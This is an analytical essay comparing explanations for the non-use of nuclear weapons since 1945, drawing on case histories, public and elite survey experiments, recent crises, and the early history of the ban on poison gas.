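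Some also thought that using nuclear weapons was wrong. General Matthew Ridgway, who took over the command in Korea, later called nuclear use for anything less than retaliation or national survival the ultimate in immorality. Truman recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. When his advisers considered destroying a dam on the Yalu, the head of the air force had the largest American conventional bomb dropped on it. The bomb left a small scar, and he reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam. Truman refused to use one. These inhibitions had limits, since in April 1951 Ridgway received authority to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

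Tannenwald finds a less obvious sign of a norm in the argument over whether Korea had suitable targets for atomic weapons. Officers who wanted to use the weapons generally believed that it did, and those who opposed using them generally believed that it did not. She concludes that inhibitions affected even technical judgments, and that Truman's distaste for the weapons before the war had left the army unprepared to use them on a battlefield. The pattern does show that attitudes influenced the assessments, but not that the attitudes were moral, since an officer could also oppose using the bombs because he wanted to keep them for a war with the Soviet Union.

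Eisenhower had fewer scruples than Truman about using nuclear weapons, and the American stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953. His National Security Council discussed nuclear use seven times in the spring of 1953, and he suggested the area around Kaesong as a good target. In May the council approved a plan to attack China if the armistice talks failed. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions and then kill them in the open with atomic weapons. The plan would have taken effect the following year, but within weeks the Chinese agreed to acceptable terms.

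Tannenwald acknowledges that Chinese decisions helped to prevent nuclear use, and claims only that the taboo stopped the Americans from using the weapons casually, which gave time for the Korean War to end. This is reasonable, though nobody knows what Eisenhower would have done if the talks had collapsed. She also found very little sign that officials in these years worried that using nuclear weapons would show the world they were usable. This matches what Schelling remembered of 1950, and it is a problem for explaining restraint in Korea by the value of an unbroken record of non-use. Officials did worry about what people would think of the United States, even before there was much of a record to protect.

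### Vietnam

The Vietnam War is a harder test, because the United States lost it. Bundy, who stayed on as Johnson's national security adviser, thought that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He also recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played little part in the decision not to use them.

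Johnson's officials feared that invading North Vietnam or launching a nuclear strike would bring China into the war, and that they might then need nuclear weapons to defeat it. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk much smaller than the civilians did. Tannenwald argues that this sharp disagreement gave political and moral objections more weight. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had both privately decided against ever using nuclear weapons first, though Rusk may have made an exception for a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. This contradicted official American policy, which relied on the threat of first use.

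The most revealing evidence comes from Samuel Cohen, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military. Cohen tried to interest the government in small nuclear weapons. In 1965 he described some hypothetical designs to State Department planners, including one in which a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would launch metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. The planners found it technically interesting but unanimously opposed it, even when he proposed setting off the explosion in the United States. Cohen concluded that the effects and the place did not matter to them, and that the taboo was on setting off any nuclear explosive in anger. His account is good evidence that officials drew the line at any use at all. But it fits Schelling's convention as well as a taboo, because planners who wanted only to keep a clear line would also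 have turned Cohen down.

Even studying the use of nuclear weapons became risky. When Communist forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh in early 1968, the American commander set up a secret group to look at nuclear options. Washington soon closed it down for fear of a leak, but rumours spread anyway, and the White House had to deny them.

Richard Nixon did not share these feelings. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides planned a massive attack on North Vietnam called Operation Duck Hook. It included mining harbours, bombing dikes and possibly using nuclear weapons to close the main passes on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Nixon hid the plan from his secretaries of state and defence until he leaked it. He cancelled it after enormous anti-war protests that October, and later blamed the public furore for the decision. Kissinger denied that the government had ever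 considered nuclear use in an actual crisis, so it remains uncertain how seriously they took the nuclear part.

Tannenwald concludes that the taboo can restrain a leader who does not believe in it if enough other people do. She sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained from using a nuclear weapon if he could have done so secretly, as he secretly bombed Cambodia.

### The Gulf War, 1991

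In the 1991 Gulf War, the conditions for using a small nuclear weapon were about as good as they could be. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, its troops were massed in open desert with few civilians near them, and many of its facilities were underground. American and allied ships in the region carried almost a thousand nuclear weapons. Military planners studied some nuclear options, mostly for responding to an Iraqi chemical or biological attack, but senior politicians never seriously discussed them. When Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about nuclear options, Powell answered, "we're not going to let that genie loose". John Sununu, the conservative White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that."

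President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not use nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His government kept this secret and hinted at the opposite, a policy that Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". Bush's decision casts doubt on Schelling's confident prediction that a president who had to go beyond conventional weapons after a devastating chemical attack would choose nuclear ones. But Bush made the decision before any such attack, and he might have reconsidered if thousands of soldiers had been killed.

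The obvious weakness of this case, as Tannenwald acknowledges, is that the coalition was winning easily and did not need nuclear weapons. She replies that the United States had good alternatives partly because the stigma had led it to develop them. This has some support, since Kennedy's officials did build up conventional forces to depend less on nuclear ones. But the reply also weakens her argument, because if a shortage of targets in Korea and a surplus of conventional bombs in the Gulf both count as results of the taboo, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Powell's and Sununu's answers are better support, since both men dismissed using nuclear weapons without discussing whether they would work.

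### How the taboo was made

Hiroshima did not create the taboo. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) reports that about 86% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings in polls taken soon after the war. Most Americans were not particularly bothered by the bomb before the 1950s. The air force expected to drop it on cities in the next war, just as it had in the last.

Poison gas was another precedent, however. Armies had used it in the First World War but hardly used it against one another in the Second. Some of the scientists hoped that the atomic bomb would also fall out of use, which American officials feared. When reports of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, played them down, apparently because radiation sounded too much like gas.

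Truman helped set the bomb apart from other weapons, although he also began building a huge arsenal. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The next year he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. Tannenwald thinks the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president first.

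The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for eliminating atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". The phrase came from Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, who later said he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapons of comparable effect. This put the atomic bomb in the same category as gas, which American officials had not wanted.

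The Soviet Union took up the cause out of self-interest, since it had larger conventional forces than the West and would have lost less from a ban on nuclear use. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb. According to Tannenwald, 500 million people signed it, many of them in communist countries where refusing would have been risky. Moscow was building its own bombs at the time, and Washington dismissed the campaign as propaganda. Tannenwald thinks this response could have worked if only Soviet diplomats had been arguing for a ban.

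On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was much more powerful than its designers had predicted. Radioactive debris from the explosion, called fallout, reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Scientists had already found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Nuclear weapons now endangered people who were not at war, including families who bought milk.

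Antinuclear protest spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States held marches and bought newspaper advertisements, and some protesters sailed into test zones. The doctor Albert Schweitzer warned about radioactivity in radio broadcasts. By the mid-1950s most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first. The timing supports Tannenwald, because the public turned against first use before most American officials did and before the Soviet Union could do much damage to American cities. But many protesters feared for their own health, and Tannenwald does not claim that morality alone moved them.

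Western governments resisted. While Dulles was trying to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary, NATO adopted a strategy of using them first against a Soviet invasion. Officials watched peace groups, tried to disrupt their meetings, withheld information about radiation and put out propaganda, some of which they knew to be false. These efforts failed. In August 1958, when advisers praised the latest weapons, Eisenhower replied that they were not as powerful as world opinion. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing, and in 1963 they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

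After that the taboo gradually became part of diplomacy. Newly independent states had joined the UN in large numbers, and from 1961 they used their votes to pass resolutions that treated nuclear use as a crime against humanity. The resolutions were not binding, but American officials felt they had to show some progress in return. In the late 1960s the United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use, which covered the nuclear-free zone Mexico had proposed in Latin America. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

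Tannenwald also accepts that states sometimes held back for reasons unconnected with morality, such as a shortage of bombs, and that each crisis without nuclear use made the next one easier to get through without it. This is close to Schelling's view, except that she thinks people who follow a convention for long enough come to feel obliged to keep it. She denies that zero use was a naturally obvious place to draw the line. In the 1950s people could choose between the view that how bad a weapon is depends on how it is used and the view that any nuclear use is wrong, and the second view won because people campaigned for it.

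### Paul's middle position

The political scientist T. V. Paul's earlier work, *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, studies why states without nuclear weapons start wars against states that have them. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul (2009) draws on both Schelling and Tannenwald to explain restraint. His explanation starts from the weapons' horrible physical effects. Because everyone knows about these effects, a state that used the weapons would look cruel, alarm other countries about its intentions and set a bad precedent. Leaders who foresee this decide not to use them even when the enemy can't hit back, which Paul calls self-deterrence. Each such decision makes the next one more likely, and a tradition forms.

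Paul explains non-use mainly by reputation, and he thinks morality matters mainly because it affects reputation. He argues that scientists, strategists, peace movements and the leaders of developing countries made nuclear use more damaging to a country's reputation by persuading people to condemn it. He also thinks that the nuclear powers partly invented the tradition for their own benefit, since other countries would be more willing to let them keep their monopoly if they promised restraint.

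Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, praises Tannenwald's case studies but calls it far-fetched to attribute non-use largely to a taboo. He argues that people with a real taboo do not discuss breaking it, while nuclear states have written plans for nuclear use and considered it in several crises. A tradition can also change under enough pressure, and he worried that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all widened the conditions under which they might use the weapons.

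Part of this criticism is mistaken, because Tannenwald had explicitly declined to claim that the taboo explained most of non-use. The point about written plans is harder to answer. Tannenwald replies that prohibitions develop slowly, and that this one has ruled out most of the uses officials considered in the 1950s, leaving only use as a last resort. She also insists that leaders talked about obligation, not just prudence. Truman and McNamara did, but Eisenhower and Nixon sound like the leaders Paul describes. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* suggests that the American public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, which may put it closer to Nixon.

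The accounts are easiest to tell apart when a nuclear strike would help win a war and nobody would retaliate, especially if the strike could also stay secret. The last row of the table covers such strikes, whether secret or not.

| | Schelling | Paul | Tannenwald |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What holds the restraint in place** | Each side expects the others to respect an obvious line and values the unbroken record | Fear of a ruined reputation, supported by an informal norm | A belief that first use is wrong, which some leaders share and others have to reckon with |
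| **Who made it** | Enemies, through unspoken bargaining and repetition | Nuclear states, under pressure from scientists, peace movements and developing countries | Campaigners, non-nuclear states and the UN, helped by Soviet propaganda and a few leaders |
| **What would erode it** | A use that pays off, or anything that blurs the line, such as peaceful nuclear explosions | A crisis in which victory matters more than reputation, or doctrines that allow more uses | Small weapons and official talk that make nuclear use seem normal, or a use that other states excuse |
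| **If use would be useful and unpunished** | Leaders refrain if the record is worth more to them than the gain, but may strike if they can hide it | Leaders refrain unless the gain exceeds the damage to their reputation, but may strike if they can hide it | Leaders who share the taboo refrain even if they could hide a strike; others refrain only if they expect an outcry |

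## Does the evidence show a taboo, a habit, deterrence or luck?

Leaders have rarely had to decide on a nuclear strike that would be both useful and unpunished, so political scientists have put hypothetical cases of this kind to members of the public and, more recently, to officials. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, cite a database of about ninety academic articles on the nuclear taboo from the past decade, more than 40% of which relied mainly on surveys. The best-known of these surveys are evidence against the view that ordinary people find nuclear use unthinkable.

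### What people would support

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino began this line of research in 2013 with *Atomic Aversion*. Their American respondents read a story about a laboratory where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to versions that differed in how much likelier the nuclear strike was to succeed, so a large difference between the groups' answers probably came from the change in the story.

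In a survey by Press, Sagan and Valentino, about one person in five preferred a nuclear strike when it was no more likely to work than a conventional one. About half preferred it when it was twice as likely to work. People with a real taboo would not have shifted so easily, and Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that military usefulness drove most of the answers. People who opposed the nuclear strike mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Schelling gave the same reason for protecting the record of non-use, and a person can accept it without abhorring nuclear weapons.

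Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then asked whether Americans had turned against Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb in 1945. Approval of the decision had fallen from 85% just after the war to about 45% in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, and many scholars took this as a sign of a growing taboo. But it is easy to disapprove of a decision seventy years later, so Sagan and Valentino wanted to see what people would say if American soldiers were about to die.

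Stanford News (2017) describes the survey, which went to a representative sample of Americans in July 2015. In the story, Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declared war. The president could send the army on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. In one version, a conventional bombing would kill 100,000 civilians. In another, a nuclear bomb would kill the same number, and in a third, a nuclear bomb would kill 2 million.

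The National Interest reports that 67% preferred the conventional bombing to the ground war, and 55.6% preferred the nuclear bombing that killed the same number of people. When the nuclear bomb would kill 2 million, 52.3% chose the ground war and almost half chose the bomb, according to The Journalist's Resource. Support was higher for a president who had already decided to use the bomb, at 59% or more, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

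The first two bombings killed the same number of civilians, so the gap of about eleven points in support between them roughly measures respondents' aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, though some of it could be chance. Killing another 1.9 million civilians lowered support by only about eight more points. Respondents had some aversion to nuclear weapons and to killing civilians, but about half of them cared more about American soldiers' lives and victory.

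Some scholars replied that people in other Western democracies had absorbed the taboo more fully than Americans had. Dill, Sagan and Valentino tested this in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), an experiment on Americans, Britons, French people and Israelis. The Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British were consistently the least willing, with the French and the Americans about equal in between. But in all four countries, a majority or close to it would support using nuclear weapons that worked better than conventional ones, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. A flat prohibition on nuclear use or on attacking civilians had little effect on the answers.

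Dill and her colleagues also found that people's answers depended partly on how much they valued compatriots over foreign civilians and how much they wanted to punish. These are moral views too, even if many people find them ugly. *Nuclear Shibboleths* makes a similar point about the surveys in general, since respondents who support a nuclear strike often appeal to self-defence. In these scenarios, respondents often put another moral idea ahead of the nuclear taboo.

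Leaders have also worried about foreign opinion. In 1950 NSC 68, a major American policy paper, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that doubts about whether it was just would be more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe. Joshua Schwartz (2024) tested the assumption that foreigners judge nuclear strikes more harshly. He gave Americans and Indians stories about nuclear strikes and varied which country launched them. He reported in Lawfare that people supported a strike by an ally or partner as readily as one by their own government, and that between 37% and 54% supported even a strike by a foreign country.

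If foreign publics are this tolerant, some of the damage to reputation that Paul writes about may exist mainly in leaders' minds, though fear of it can still restrain them. But Schwartz surveyed two countries that have nuclear weapons, and he pointed out that none of the hypothetical targets had them. The outrage that worried Truman's officials was in Asian countries without the bomb, whose people could easily picture themselves as the next target.

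### Does the question decide the answer?

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery suspected that the design of the Iran survey had produced some of its result, so they reran it with variations in 2020. Smetana and colleagues report that fewer people supported destroying the city after being reminded of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells also found that giving people vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear explosion reduced support for nuclear use.

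Sagan and Valentino replied to Carpenter and Montgomery in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* They had found their own results deeply troubling, and had proposed that researchers look for ways to blunt the instincts those results revealed. The two sides are closer than they look. Carpenter and Montgomery showed that the norm against killing civilians works when somebody invokes it, and Sagan and Valentino showed that it has much less effect otherwise. It is hard to say which situation is more like a real crisis, in which lawyers, bishops, allies and opposition politicians would be reminding people of the rules while the president talked on television about dead soldiers.

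Support for nuclear use also depends on who the enemy is. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies* reports that only 44% of Americans would support using nuclear weapons if a NATO ally suffered a nuclear attack, even though the pollsters reminded them that the United States had promised to defend its allies this way. The taboo is much weaker against retaliation than against first use, yet fewer people supported this retaliation than chose to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city in another survey's scenario. The obvious explanation is that Russia could destroy American cities and the Iran in the scenario could not. The two surveys asked different questions in different years, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction fits deterrence better than a taboo. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko likewise found low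 support among Japanese, South Koreans and Americans for nuclear strikes on North Korea, which can retaliate.

The survey result that looks most like a taboo comes from Russia. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russian respondents would not support even a demonstration nuclear explosion in an unpopulated area. *Nuclear Shibboleths* points out that concern for civilians cannot explain this, since nobody would have died. Fear that a demonstration would start a nuclear war could explain it, though.

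Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object to invented scenarios altogether because they leave out the political stakes that shape opinion in a real dispute. They built their experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 presidential campaign. The newest work, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), returns to the Iran scenario in a series of online experiments begun in 2019. Participants' answers depended on context, on how they think, and on their personal traits. The paper concludes that people have no general attitude to nuclear weapons in war, and warns against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis will avoid using them.

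No single percentage measures the taboo's strength. The surveys have not settled whether the public would restrain a president or encourage him, because researchers can get either result by changing the scenario. But people who found nuclear use unthinkable would answer much the same way in every scenario, and most of these surveys include few such people.

### What officials would do

The surveys would matter less if leaders felt a restraint that the public does not. Tannenwald's best evidence was about leaders, who have to live with the decision and know more about the weapons. Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the elite players worried about both retaliation and looking like warmongers.

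Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment on people closer to power than the usual respondents. They asked 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones who worked on policy to imagine advising the president or prime minister. In one scenario, the leader had warned Iran that any use of chemical weapons would bring a devastating nuclear response. Iran then fired missiles carrying nerve agents at American or British bases, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. The leader could reply with a few nuclear missiles, which had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, or with many conventional ones, which had a moderate chance and would do less collateral damage. Some participants read that 81% of the public would support a nuclear response, and others that 81% would oppose it.

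The poll made a large difference. Among the American employees, 34% were likely to advise a nuclear strike when the poll showed that the public opposed it, and 57% when it showed support. The figures rose from 26% to 42% among the British employees and from 19% to 35% among the parliamentarians, though the parliamentarians' result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. These results suggest that public opinion could restrain other officials as it restrained Nixon, but also that it could push them towards nuclear use, as it might well do after thousands of soldiers had died from nerve gas.

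A third of the American employees would probably have advised first use even though they believed that four voters in five opposed it, so they did not find it unthinkable. There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The employees came from an online survey platform and had never advised a president, and a leader who had already threatened a nuclear response would lose credibility by not carrying it out. Smetana and colleagues also cite earlier research that found strong aversion among elites even when a nuclear strike had major military advantages. The parliamentarians, who are used to answering for their decisions, were the most reluctant of the three groups.

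In another scenario, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons against an aircraft carrier group and the South Korean port of Busan. Participants were more willing to advise a nuclear strike, and the poll shifted their answers by only 9 to 11 points. This fits Tannenwald's view that the prohibition applies mainly to first use. It also suggests that once another country has broken the taboo, officials would have one less reason to hold back.

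### Smaller and more accurate weapons

*Nuclear Shibboleths* criticises the survey research for asking only whether calculation or morality restrains people. Besides the taboo, people may object morally to nuclear weapons because they kill too many civilians, an objection that applies to any weapon that does the same. For most of the nuclear age nobody needed to separate this objection from the taboo, because almost any nuclear strike would have killed huge numbers of civilians.

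Newer weapons may separate these objections from one another. The American Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead, and about half of the warheads fired would land within 120 to 200 metres of the target. The B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. The article cites one estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minutemen and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. Such estimates could be far off because fallout and fire are hard to predict, and a precise nuclear weapon would still devastate a city.

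If the low estimate were right, someone who objects to nuclear weapons because of civilian deaths would have little reason to object to the new ones, but someone who holds the taboo would object as much as before. Campaigners have often condemned nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, so supporters of the new weapons can easily answer that these are more precise. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter gave this answer in the 1980s, when Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence for relying on mass slaughter. He said there were moral grounds for building weapons that killed fewer people by accident. On Tannenwald's account, people established the line against nuclear use through argument, so other people could undo it the same way. Schelling could have raised the same objection to precise weapons as to the neutron bomb.

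The article also raises the possibility that asking thousands of people whether they would approve of a nuclear strike teaches some of them that a strike is a normal thing to consider. Smetana and colleagues ended their survey with a debriefing to offset any such effect.

### Fear, uselessness and luck

In the surveys, fewer people favour a strike when the enemy can hit back, which supports the deterrence explanation where it was already strongest. Fear of setting a precedent may explain some of the restraint towards countries without the bomb, and many respondents in *Atomic Aversion* gave this reason. But Tannenwald found little sign of this fear among officials during the Korean War, and it doesn't explain why a nuclear bomb sets a precedent when an equally destructive fire raid does not.

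Another possible explanation is that nuclear weapons were rarely useful. Since the 1970s conventional bombs have become accurate enough to hit many targets that once seemed to need nuclear weapons. This probably explains more of the record than admirers of the taboo admit. It doesn't explain why some officials refused to use a nuclear weapon they believed would work, as Truman did over the Yalu dam. Usefulness can also change. William Perry, a former American defence secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that he could not imagine recommending a nuclear first strike, because it would likely end civilisation. The same year James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, considered whether precision made the weapons more usable and said, "It could be."

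Luck matters most for accidents and misunderstandings. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, who had lost contact with Moscow and thought that war might have begun, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, is said to have talked him out of it, although the survivors' accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing it.

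Luck cannot explain why Powell dismissed nuclear options in 1991, because he did so deliberately. But it does limit how much the length of the record proves. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without it would be about 44% (0.99^81). If a strong norm had cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance would be about 92%. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are therefore only about twice as likely with the strong norm as without it.

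If the risk of nuclear use had been 4% a year, the chance of 81 years without it would have been less than 4%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. This calculation assumes that every year was equally dangerous, which is false, since 1962 was much more dangerous than 1995. The record also cannot distinguish a very low risk from a moderate risk combined with some luck. Officials' private writings and conversations are better evidence of a norm, so Tannenwald's archival research matters more than the length of the record.

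### What states have said and done since 2022

Russia has said a great deal about nuclear weapons since it invaded Ukraine. In September 2022, after a string of defeats, Putin promised to use all available means to defend Russian territory and added that this was not a bluff. Nine days later, when announcing the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, he said the United States had created a precedent by bombing Japan. In November 2024 Russia published a new doctrine that widened the conditions for nuclear use. The doctrine treats an attack by a non-nuclear state that has a nuclear state's support as a joint attack.

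Russia's actions were more cautious. In November 2022 its army retreated from Kherson, the capital of one of the regions it had just annexed. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's own Kursk region and stayed for months. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon either time, nor after the drone attack on its bombers in 2025. It did announce it was moving short-range nuclear weapons to Belarus, withdraw its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and fire a new nuclear-capable missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. These steps frightened people and were part of the reason Western governments hesitated over some arms deliveries.

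American officials had warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, another possible reason for Russia's restraint besides Chinese and Indian objections and the doubts of Russian officers. The case is therefore poor evidence that Russian leaders find nuclear use abhorrent, but better evidence that other governments will defend the norm. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared both the use of nuclear weapons and the threat to use them inadmissible. By including threats, the declaration went further than Tannenwald's taboo.

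India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India bombed targets inside Pakistan, and both sides used aircraft, drones and missiles. India hit several air bases, including one near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials indicated that the body that controls those weapons would meet, but the defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place. Both countries accepted a ceasefire on 10 May, and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said afterwards that India would not give in to nuclear blackmail.

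India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so deterrence is enough to explain why neither used them. India also sent no tanks across the border, and Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons are mainly meant to stop a tank invasion. If the two countries conclude that they can bomb each other's air bases without starting a nuclear war, they may go further next time, and neither knows where the other's limit is.

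The lapse of New START in February 2026 is a weaker test of the norm than it looks. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, and in September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The lapse matters more for Tannenwald's account than for Schelling's, because she thinks arms control helped give the taboo its authority.

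The talk of renewed testing is more relevant to Schelling's line. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. The United States last exploded one in 1992. His energy secretary said within days that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, and Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. Only an actual explosion would have blurred the line in the way Schelling feared.

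Many of the surveys use Iran as the enemy. The American attacks on Iran since June 2025 have not included a nuclear strike on Pickaxe Mountain, which a taboo, a convention or a lack of need would explain about equally well. No president had to choose between a nuclear strike and the deaths of 20,000 soldiers, so nobody knows whether he would have made the same choice as the survey respondents.

### What is left of the two accounts

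The evidence supports Schelling's account fairly well. Fear of setting a precedent is a common reason for opposing nuclear use, and even states that constantly threaten each other have treated any nuclear use as the line that matters. The evidence is weaker for his idea that the record becomes more valuable every year. Johnson seems to have believed it in 1964, but many people in the surveys would accept ending seventy years of non-use for a better chance of destroying the target. Schelling's line is also easier to see than to justify, and precise weapons may lead people to question it.

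The evidence supports a narrower version of Tannenwald's account. In surveys, the public does not regard nuclear use as unthinkable, nor do some officials. But some leaders did regard it as wrong, others complained in private that they could not ignore people who did, and governments still condemn each other for threatening it. Carpenter and Montgomery's results also support her history of antinuclear campaigning, since their respondents cared more about the rules when reminded of them. A norm like this needs people to keep invoking it, and it may be weakest among people who have never heard the argument for it.

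Non-use is probably a convention for most of those involved and a taboo for some, and deterrence probably accounts for much of the restraint between nuclear rivals. This mixture may be more robust than any one of its parts, because a leader who feels no moral objection may still fear retaliation, a bad precedent or a furious ally. But because the motives are mixed, nobody can say how much restraint would remain if one of them disappeared.

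The nuclear case can teach us only so much because it is a single history. Nuclear states have fought a dozen or so wars without using the weapons, but each of those decisions depended partly on the earlier ones. Bush and Powell, for example, knew what had happened in Korea and Vietnam. Nor can we compare this history with one in which Truman used the bomb in Korea. It shows that such restraint is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely restraint was. It also can't separate the causes, because they were all present together: an unmistakable explosion, horrifying effects, a handful of owners, the fear of retaliation, and decades of campaigning. Finding out which of them a prohibition needs requires studying weapons and technologies that lacked some of them.

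## How have prohibitions on other weapons and technologies formed and failed?

Poison gas, the bombing of cities, blinding lasers, human cloning and the genetic editing of embryos have all been subject to prohibitions, in circumstances quite unlike those of the atomic bomb. Governments agreed to some of these bans before anyone had used the technology and to others afterwards. The bans differed in scope, and responses to violations varied widely.

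The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that successful norms grow in three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to accept a new standard. Once enough governments have accepted it, a cascade begins, and others follow largely because they want the approval of their peers. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted, as most now do with women's right to vote. Suffrage campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty countries, and about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

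Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between the first two stages at about a third of all states. They add that some states matter more than others, so a ban on a weapon needs support from some of the countries that make it. Many norms never reach the tipping point. The stages describe how governments come to endorse a norm, not whether they will keep to it in a war.

### Poison gas

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, before any army had a usable gas weapon, governments promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise covered only wars among the parties, and it lapsed if an outsider joined in (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). Price (2013) argues in *The World's Red Line*, which excerpts his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, that delegates agreed easily because nobody had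 the weapon yet or thought it very important.

By 1914 Britain, France, Germany and Russia had all accepted the declaration banning projectiles that spread poison gas, so on paper the ban was well past the tipping point. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of chlorine cylinders, which were not projectiles, and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. The following month a member of the British parliament asked whether any agreement forbade releasing gas from cylinders. According to Hansard (1915), the parliamentary record, the minister conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles, but said that its purpose was obviously to prevent the spread of gas by any means. By September British troops were releasing chlorine themselves.

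Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War and injured about a million, but revulsion at it was less widespread than it now seems. Price points out that the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* fear tanks more than gas. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been gassed himself, later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it one of the most humane weapons of all. The American general Amos Fries wanted to ban its use only against cities and noncombatants, the same rule that applied to bombs and shells. If his view had prevailed, gas would probably have become an ordinary weapon.

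Price gives the failed declaration of 1899 much of the credit for preventing this. Other weapons caused outrage when used in particular ways, such as against the wounded or the shipwrecked, but gas was controversial even against enemy troops because the law had already singled it out. The older stigma of poison also helped, which the historian Christopher Capozzola, in an interview with MIT News (2013), traces to antiquity, when people thought poison treacherous and dishonourable. So the 1899 ban still influenced what people argued about ten years after it had failed to restrain anyone in 1915.

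The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, however an army delivered it, along with bacteriological weapons. Many governments joined but reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made it in effect a ban on first use. Italy broke it by using mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate on a comparable scale.

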